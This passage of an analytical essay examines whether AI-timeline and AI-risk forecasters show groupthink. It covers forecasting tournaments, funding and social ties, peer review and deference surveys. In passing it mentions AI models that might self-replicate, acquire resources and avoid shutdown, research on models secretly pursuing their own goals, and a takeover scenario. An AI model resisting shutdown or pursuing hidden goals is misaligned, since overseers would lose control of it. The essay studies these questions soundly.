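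Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They put more than a thousand people, recruited online, in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one person was at the centre and everybody else saw only that person's guess. Participants answered alone and then revised twice after seeing what their contacts thought.

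Guesses became more alike in both kinds of network. Where everyone had equal influence, the group's average also became more accurate, because the people who started closest to the truth tended to revise least and the others moved towards them. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central person's guess. This helped only when it also brought the average closer to the truth, and more often the group's error grew.

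So it matters whether AI forecasters influence each other about equally or mostly follow a few famous people. Even if their influence is equal, they may not get the benefit that Becker and colleagues found, because it depends on knowledgeable people sticking to their estimates. People who know something about a quantity can often tell that they do. But nobody has seen superintelligence arrive, so forecasters who won't change their predicted date for it may be stubborn rather than well informed.

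Dense networks can also lead a group to abandon the better of two methods too early, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed with computer simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Each simulated scientist uses whichever method looks best so far, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If the better method has a run of bad luck early on and everyone is in touch with everyone else, they all hear about it and give the method up, and then nobody collects the results that would have corrected the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists haven't heard the bad news and keep using the method. The sparse networks took longer to settle but were more likely to settle on the better method. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found in further simulations that this advantage appears mainly when the problem is hard,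 for example when the two methods are nearly equal.

The history of stomach ulcers looks much like this. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how researchers long disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers, until an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria and research on that explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that the cause was bacterial. The paper argues for diverse teams of AI agents, but it draws on research about human groups, including Zollman's.

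AI forecasters cannot stop evidence from arriving in quite this way, because AI companies will release their next models whatever anybody predicts, and forecasts can then be checked against what those models can do. But forecasters do influence what people measure. If nearly everyone agrees that the time horizon on software tasks is the main measure to track, fewer researchers will spend a year building a test of something else, and a weakness outside software could go unnoticed for longer.

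### The persuasion tournament

These experiments used questions with known answers, and none of them concerned AI. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, debated threats to humanity, including AI. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks as well as AI. The tournament ended in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

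*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team, and finally everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

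The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030, and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. They could not promise to pay prizes in 2100 for accuracy on long-range questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already identified slow feedback as a reason why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions, in which each participant predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored higher the closer they came.

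Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade others, but they mostly failed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

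Discussion changed how much forecasters agreed with others in their own group. One question asked when an AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' final median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. On another question, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42% and the AI experts' tripled.

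The superforecasters, rather than the AI specialists, drew together, which counts against the view that the specialists are the conformists. But this is weak evidence about the specialists, because only nine of them answered the question about dates and five the question about Bostrom, and one unusual answer can triple the spread of a group of five. The superforecasters' convergence is also hard to interpret, for the reason that Lorenz and colleagues found. The superforecasters may have learned from one another or just moved closer together.

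Both groups had access to outside opinion. In arguing for shorter timelines, teams wrote that people who had long thought about the subject tended to expect AI sooner. They also cited forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

The final forecasts of danger were far apart. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100, along with the median for the fifth of the group that did best at reciprocal scoring.

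| Event by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Different timelines explain only part of this gap, because the two groups also disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts.

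The experts' median estimates were higher than the superforecasters' for every extinction risk, with the largest gap on AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the gap on AI may come from a general difference in how people think about catastrophes, since groupthink about AI alone would not explain why someone also worries more about nuclear war.

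Among both experts and superforecasters, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores, which measure this skill, are more accurate on short-range questions. They may be good judges in general, but nobody knows whether they are also more accurate over decades. If they are, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

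Hadshar also gives a reason for doubt, which is that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know one another. Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Someone who assumes this and gives a low estimate will do well at predicting superforecasters, who mostly give low estimates, without having any special insight into AI. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

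Later results have not settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of these results thought that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the result.

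The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and participants had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays and questioned AI risk specialists. Moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative.

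At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and argument had closed hardly any of the gap. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

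In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms that the other side used, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The two groups also agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline forecasts. Both thought it very likely (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

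The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would take over from people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every human would be very hard, and that people would respond to early signs of danger. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments with little real-world evidence. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and it started from the observation that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents as they spread across the world.

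The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. The best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5% on average. Most of this expected narrowing comes from cases in which no such ability appears and the concerned participant lowers their estimate slightly. If the ability did appear, the pair would disagree more, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise by several percentage points and the sceptic's would barely change.

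Rosenberg and colleagues also ranked the questions by how much each group expected to learn from the answer, which depends on how likely an event is and how much it would change people's minds. Among questions with answers by 2030, each group's top question was about the opinions of its own side. The sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group expected to learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change.

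Participants may have been conforming, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they treated their peers' opinions as information. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something surprising. Following them is sensible, but it is also how cascades work. If several forecasters each wait for the others to move, evidence that would have convinced any of them alone may have less effect than it should. This effect is easy to exaggerate, though. For the typical participant, learning the answer to their group's top question would provide only about 1–2% of the information they would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

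Failing to converge is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their collaborations with opponents. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said that it was complicated. Those scholars often had new experiments to argue about, whereas forecasters can't run experiments on the year 2100.

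### Strangers and colleagues

Both AI projects provide evidence against the idea that the gap exists mainly because the two sides never talk. After concerned participants spent eight weeks with capable critics, their median had fallen by only five percentage points, partly for other reasons. One sceptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity", but if those silos had produced the group's views simply by keeping out counterarguments, the views should have changed more once the group heard the counterarguments.

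The projects are much less informative about influence within the AI forecasting community. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed strongly and could defend their positions well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. People chosen this way are unlikely to be the easiest to persuade. They also arrived with settled opinions, and any pressure from friends or colleagues that helped form those opinions came before the project began.

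The participants also had little to lose by disagreeing. The institute paid them by the hour to argue with strangers for two months, and afterwards they returned to their usual circles. A young researcher at an AI safety organisation may depend on like-minded people for their salary, reputation and most of their social life, and may stay for years. People who resist an opponent's arguments for eight weeks can still drift towards their colleagues' views.

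Researchers could test this more closely by recording people's forecasts when they apply for jobs at AI safety organisations and again two years later, then comparing those who narrowly got a job with those who narrowly missed out. If the new employees' forecasts moved towards their colleagues' and the other applicants' did not, the job would be the likely cause, though their colleagues might have persuaded them with good arguments.

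## How cohesive and insulated the AI forecasting community is

Sociologists, journalists and members of the AI forecasting community have described its jobs, money and friendships, and their accounts allow a rough check for each of Janis's antecedents of groupthink. Most of these accounts cover AI safety researchers in general, a larger group, many of whom have never published a forecast. Nobody has counted how many AI forecasters depend on like-minded people for their income and most of their social life.

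Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published the fullest academic description of the community in 2024. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they studied four sites where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements, including effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future), have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Activity at each site supports the others. For example, a student might be advised to work on AI risk, read forecasts that make the work seem urgent, and then publish research on a forum that later forecasters read.

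This seems right as a description, but Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other communities in the same depth, so their study can't show whether AI forecasters are more closed than other specialists. Climate science, for example, also has career advisers, projections, journals and prizes.

### Money, jobs and friendships

Government agencies fund little research on AI alignment, so most nonprofits in the field depend on donors who worry about advanced AI. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that these donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "transformative AI". The same circle of donors supports MATS and ARENA, which train new alignment researchers. A newcomer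 can therefore get training, a first grant and a first job from people who all rely on the same few funders.

Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The article still criticises the funder's circle at length, so taking Coefficient Giving's money evidently doesn't stop every recipient from publishing such criticism.

Staff also move between organizations in the field. METR is the most important example because so many forecasters use its time-horizon measurements. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the AI companies whose models it tests, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. Transformer also reports that Christiano's spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient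 Giving.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder, where he had led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its grants. Somebody summed up those beliefs early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team's work included a well-known report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra. Open Philanthropy was therefore both producing AI forecasts and using such forecasts to decide how much to spend on AI risk. That is a sensible way to run a foundation, but it means that grant applicants could read its views on timelines before they applied.

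The ties reach into forecasting contests as well. Peter Wildeford, who came first among 2,975 entrants in a contest run by Metaculus and the blog Astral Codex Ten, leads two organisations linked to effective altruism. In *Open Thread 419*, the blog's host congratulates Wildeford and mentions often relying on Wildeford's writing for opinions about geopolitics. The host is Scott Alexander, one of the authors of *AI 2027*. (Wildeford earned the win by predicting accurately, so this is also a reminder that people in a small circle can be good at their work.)

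Friendships are harder to document. Transformer reports that almost every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. London is the other main centre. Some people in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and socialise online only with one another. Much of this has an innocent explanation, according to Transformer, because the field was tiny and worked almost alone for close to a decade. Academics often marry academics for similar reasons.

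Two doctoral students at Columbia University tried to map the field's working relationships in *What holds AI safety together?*. They took 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and linked every pair of co-authors. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Authors with more than one affiliation across their papers made up less than 10% of the total but over 60% of those who most often lay on the shortest path between others. Many of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less widely than the leading universities.

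The map probably makes the field look more connected than it is. The students began with landmark papers and found others through reading lists, forums and the work of prominent researchers, so they were likely to collect papers by people who knew one another. The papers averaged at least nine authors, and a paper with nine authors creates 36 links between them. When the students asked for comments, one reader pointed out that the MATS programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, also found that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies, but it seems to come from the same project and may not be separate confirmation.

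None of this measures cohesiveness directly, because people can share an office, a funder and co-authors without feeling much attachment to one another.

There is also plenty of hostility. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praises the company for taking bold stands, then calls its safety culture inadequate and some of its actions deeply disappointing. In Connor Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, the complaint is that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. (This is a different Williams from the philosopher who described the community's shared view of AI.)

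These quarrels are good evidence that the community has no single loyalty, but weaker evidence that its members think independently about timelines, because people on both sides usually assume that very powerful AI is coming soon. Two people can disagree sharply about whether Anthropic is careful enough and still agree completely about what it will soon be able to build.

### Who checks the work

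Much AI safety research appears first, or only, on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must earn existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In most sciences, by contrast, researchers have to satisfy anonymous reviewers, some of whom dislike their whole approach.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given for avoiding the usual machine-learning conferences and journals. They said that they didn't know how to write papers for them, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. They also said that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is close to a definition of insulation.

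Others told Transformer that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center imagined someone who expects AGI within two years and feels there is no time to stand around writing. That person may be right about the urgency, but their forecast gives them a reason to avoid reviewers who might have found a mistake in it, and this reason gets stronger as the predicted timeline gets shorter.

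Skipping peer review also causes problems outside forecasting. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complained to Transformer that newcomers from AI safety neglect mainstream publications and so tend to reinvent existing methods. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) saw a related danger in studies of whether AI models secretly pursue their own goals. They said most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already thought AGI could be near, which created a constant risk of researcher bias and groupthink. Their warning is credible, partly because they worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and took the danger from AI seriously. However, they didn't count the overlapping authors or test whether the overlap had changed anyone's conclusions.

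In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. However, new papers can seldom cite a replication of themselves, because other researchers have not had time to attempt one. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study.

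Peer review does not guarantee outside scrutiny either. Researchers across machine learning now circulate papers before review, and overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to review them. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors of the special journal issue that carried Ahmed and colleagues' paper argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a forecaster who leaves LessWrong for a leading conference may encounter the influence of the same companies there.

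Collaboration patterns are another sign of how insulated researchers are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared AI safety with AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions and includes many well-qualified critics of AI safety. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations linked people in the same category. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the figure to 90.7%, so contact between the fields depends heavily on a few people.

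Roytburg and Miller avoided the Columbia students' sampling problem by taking whole conferences instead of following links from paper to paper. But they also excluded preprints, where much of the relevant community publishes. Half of the authors in the network (51%) had used both safety and ethics keywords, so the fields are less separate than the headline figure suggests. The study also does not compare their separation with that of other neighbouring specialisms. Randomly shuffling the authors' labels produced much less separation, but it would do the same for other specialisms, such as heart surgery and brain surgery. Most importantly, the study covers research papers and does not measure anybody's forecast.

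### What members say about themselves

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, mentioning its neglect of AI ethics, academia and the social sciences, and its off-putting jargon. Cotra criticised safety researchers who keep their results secret, because their work then gets little feedback from people with other perspectives. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way.

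The interviews also contain some of the best evidence that people in the field disagree. McLean found more disagreement than expected, and thought the field was more divided on many important questions than outsiders might think. Seven respondents expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. These numbers are minimums, because McLean did not ask everyone about every topic.

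However, McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions and asked them not to defer to others, and both choices would bring out disagreement. The sample was also narrow because everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The interviews show that insiders disagree about a good deal when asked for their independent impressions, but they cannot show how much of that disagreement survives in published forecasts.

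Forecasters also invite criticism in public, which few of the presidential advisers Janis studied did. The AI Futures Project offers an interactive version of its timelines model, so readers can change assumptions they distrust and see how the forecast changes. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. On the community's own forums, members regularly post long attacks on its reasoning, recruitment and social pressures, and other members argue with them in the comments.

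This openness probably reaches mostly people who are already interested, because someone has to follow AI forecasting quite closely before they will enter a contest for rival scenarios or form an opinion about a parameter in a timelines model. A model also limits which objections its users can express. Readers can make the simulated growth of AI's research ability slower, for instance, but a model of AI capabilities has no setting for Kapoor and colleagues' argument that institutions will determine the pace of AI's effects. Patel's interviews reach a much wider audience and include dissenters such as Ege Erdil, though Erdil is also an AI researcher and so hardly an outsider.

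Public outreach mostly spreads the community's ideas to outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since the previous year. This content may persuade voters, but it doesn't bring economists or neuroscientists into the debate over whether the forecasts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did more to reduce the community's insulation, although Open Philanthropy paid for it.

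Complaints about insularity come from a fairly small circle. Krueger and Adam Gleave both appear in Transformer's article and among McLean's 17 experts, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, published the interviews. Transformer also quotes Summerfield and colleagues' warning at length. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which calls the field "dynamic, yet insular", takes part of its description from earlier research on the community. The complaint may well be correct, but these four sources are not four independent investigations of it.

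### Leaders, methods, backgrounds and threats

Some people's opinions carry unusual weight in the community, though it has no leader in Janis's sense. Four of McLean's respondents thought that too few members think for themselves, and that some are too willing to adopt the views of an elite that includes Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. (A survey of whom people defer to is more exact.) If these three are leaders, they are not promoting one solution, since Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Christiano.

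Funders and employers may have more influence over what people work on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" for what Hendrycks considers misguided enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that everyone had a reason to join in, since students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work on the subject, so at least one large employer was willing to move away from a popular research area.

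Janis's criticism of poor procedure does not fit AI timelines well, because the best-known forecasts have defined milestones, a written method and regular revisions. Estimates of p(doom) are often much less explicit. A single number may combine judgements about timelines, technical progress, politics and human nature, and the forecaster may never write down how much each contributed. Nine of McLean's respondents thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments that had little connection to evidence, though several said that research had since become more empirical.

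Similar backgrounds are easier to find. Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field. Two of McLean's respondents complained that people trained in computer science and mathematics give too little weight to other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield gave the example of "human values", which researchers often treat as a list that everyone shares, while social scientists are more likely to see values as something people keep working out with one another.

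*Whose Safety?* makes a stronger claim about ideology. It cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace AI safety to a family of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and connect these to eugenics. The overlap among the recent movements supports the charge of similar ideology, but the connection to eugenics is a different kind of criticism that doesn't help anyone judge whether a forecast of 2030 is too early.

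The field is also growing, which should make backgrounds more varied. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. But even with thousands of applicants, the programme would add little variety if it chose those who already reasoned like its mentors.

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years live with an external threat more extreme than most of the ones Janis studied. They also face political opposition. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were attacking safety advocates as "doomers". Such attacks can push people closer together. But there is little evidence of the hopelessness or low self-esteem that Janis also linked to groupthink. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20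 people in AI safety and governance after a run of political setbacks, and its title summarizes their mood. Unlike the threat from a hostile army, the size of this threat depends on the forecast, so a person who came to expect slower progress would feel less threatened.

| Antecedent | Verdict for the AI forecasting community | Strength of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesiveness | Probably high within small circles in the Bay Area and London; lower between nonprofits and companies | Moderate for the ties, weak for attachment |
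| Insulation | Partial: forecasters debate in public, but few have to satisfy outside reviewers | Moderate |
| Leader promotes a solution | Absent across the network; possible inside single organisations | Weak |
| No methodical procedure | Mostly absent for detailed timelines; more likely for p(doom) | Moderate |
| Similar backgrounds and ideology | Present, though recruitment is widening | Moderate |
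| Stressful situation | Threat present; no clear sign of low self-esteem | Weak |

Three of the better predictors of groupthink in McCauley's historical cases were insulation, similar backgrounds, and a leader who promotes one solution. The first two are at least partly present in the AI forecasting community, but the network as a whole has no such leader. These conditions are enough to make groupthink plausible, but far fewer than Janis required for a diagnosis.

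### Why the same people might agree anyway

If everyone at a small nonprofit expects superintelligence by 2030, they may have persuaded one another, they may have applied for the job because they already believed it, or believing it may have helped them keep the job. If cohesion is responsible, new employees should arrive with varied views and drift towards those of their friends at work. If selection is responsible, they should already agree when they arrive. If money is responsible, their opinions should follow the interests of whoever pays them, and change when they change employer.

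Selection can affect which arguments get developed, as well as who stays in the field. The longest books about homeopathy are mostly by homeopaths, because doctors who think it is nonsense spend little time on it. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe absurd is unlikely to spend five years writing the best possible reply. A newcomer who reads everything available may then find detailed arguments for the risk and hurried objections to it. The newcomer could reasonably conclude that the first side has thought harder, which is true, but partly because the people who would have developed the objections left early.

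Critics on the community's own forums have made this argument, and some also suspect social pressure. They note that people who move to the Bay Area often become more worried about AI. This pattern is consistent with cohesion, but movers are also likely to be people whose worry was already growing, and in the Bay Area they meet researchers with unpublished information. A simple comparison of forecasts before and after the move would not separate these three effects.

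Financial interest is the easiest motive to suspect. Nolan describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At that valuation, the company's pledged shares would be worth about $50 billion, more than 200 times what Coefficient Giving has spent on transformative AI since January 2024. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* also describes enormous sums going to nonprofits. If even a small part reaches AI safety groups, many of the people who forecast AI's dangers will depend on the financial success of an AI company.

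Such interests could explain agreement on timelines better than agreement on danger. AI companies gain when investors believe their technology will soon be powerful, and safety nonprofits gain when donors believe there is little time left. Their interests diverge on danger, because a nonprofit can raise money by warning of a catastrophe that a company would rather call manageable. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. Such a filter would affect even forecasters with no financial interest, because they read what the companies publish.

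But money doesn't explain some individuals' views well. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and still gives short timelines, and nonprofits that hope for a share of Anthropic's wealth would do better to stay friendly with the company than to quarrel with it.

### What a network study would measure

Nobody appears to have published a study that could separate these explanations for AI forecasts. The co-authorship maps come closest, but they only show who wrote papers together, and people can influence each other's timelines without co-authoring anything.

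A proper study would start with everyone who has published a dated forecast on AI, including economists and sceptics, so that the researchers would not decide in advance who belongs to the community. It would separately record shared employers, shared funders, shared homes, close friendships and whose work each person reads, with a start date for each tie. Each forecaster would answer the same questions repeatedly, giving both an independent impression and a final forecast. The researchers could then check whether people moved towards their contacts' views after a tie formed or already agreed beforehand. They would also need the same data on another group, perhaps superforecasters or epidemiologists, to tell whether AI forecasters are unusually close.

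Even this would leave a problem, because two friends who both read METR's latest report may change their forecasts in the same week without influencing each other. It would help to study sudden changes in the network that have nothing to do with AI. In November 2022, for example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, a large source of grants for AI safety and related causes. Some groups lost their funder almost overnight. If researchers could recover those groups' forecasts from before and after the collapse, they could compare them with the forecasts of similar groups that had other donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, but both sets of forecasters saw it.

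## Whom forecasters defer to and which sources they share

People who have no office, funder or friend in common may still give the same AI timeline because they read the same report or copied the same person. Clarke (2022) raised this worry in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when asking people for their timelines had become fashionable. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of those who gave dates had formed an independent impression, and noticed that few explained how they had reached their answer. People might be treating each other's dates as independent evidence when all the dates came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

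If so, people would be too sure of their dates, since hearing one view from thirty acquaintances feels like thirty reasons to believe it. Groups who talk mainly to each other could drift towards similar dates for no good reason. People might also trust the wrong forecasters and never find out, because they never had to explain their choice. Clarke suggested that people say whom they are deferring to. If two people both answer "2040" and one adds that the date is Ajeya Cotra's, listeners know not to count that answer as a separate opinion.

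Clarke had no data behind the figure of ten, which was only an example. A commenter on the post supplied an anecdote. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. At least some of the dozen opinions therefore led back to one man, but he was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later. (The commenter was writing four years afterwards and had forgotten what the threshold was.)

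### The deference survey

Clarke also ran a survey in October 2022, at Kokotajlo's suggestion. In it, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own "inside view", meaning their independent impression, and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

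Some of these people relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so Clarke and a colleague also grouped the answers. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's best-known report in a cluster around Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Kokotajlo by himself. That left the five leading names in only three schools of thought. A community that defers to both Cotra and Kokotajlo will have few sources but no shared date, because around that time Cotra's dates were 2040 or 2050, while Kokotajlo was talking about five or seven years.

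The survey was small and open to anyone who saw the invitation, so it may not represent the forums' users, let alone the people who publish forecasts. It recorded the order in which people ranked their choices, but not how much they deferred to each. Someone who repeats Cotra's date would give the same answer as someone who moves their own date slightly towards hers. The survey probably also missed some deference, because the people named less often may have deferred to those named more often.

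The popularity of the "inside view" is the survey's best evidence against Clarke's worry, but some people doubted that respondents really had one. One reader suspected that respondents claimed a view of their own because it sounded impressive. A respondent later admitted to having perhaps been too eager to claim one, and described having confusion, objections to other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" to this respondent, who would have given them less weight if they had been new. If many respondents were like this, some of those who voted for "myself" were in fact deferring to Cotra.

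People can make this mistake honestly. Suppose a respected researcher says that AGI is ten years away and gives three technical reasons. As another commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, a listener may feel persuaded by the reasons but mostly be trusting the researcher. The reasons are also a biased sample, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to repeat the arguments for it. One way to check whether the listener understood the argument or just copied the date is to ask which facts would change their estimate. Someone who copied the date will probably struggle to name a few.

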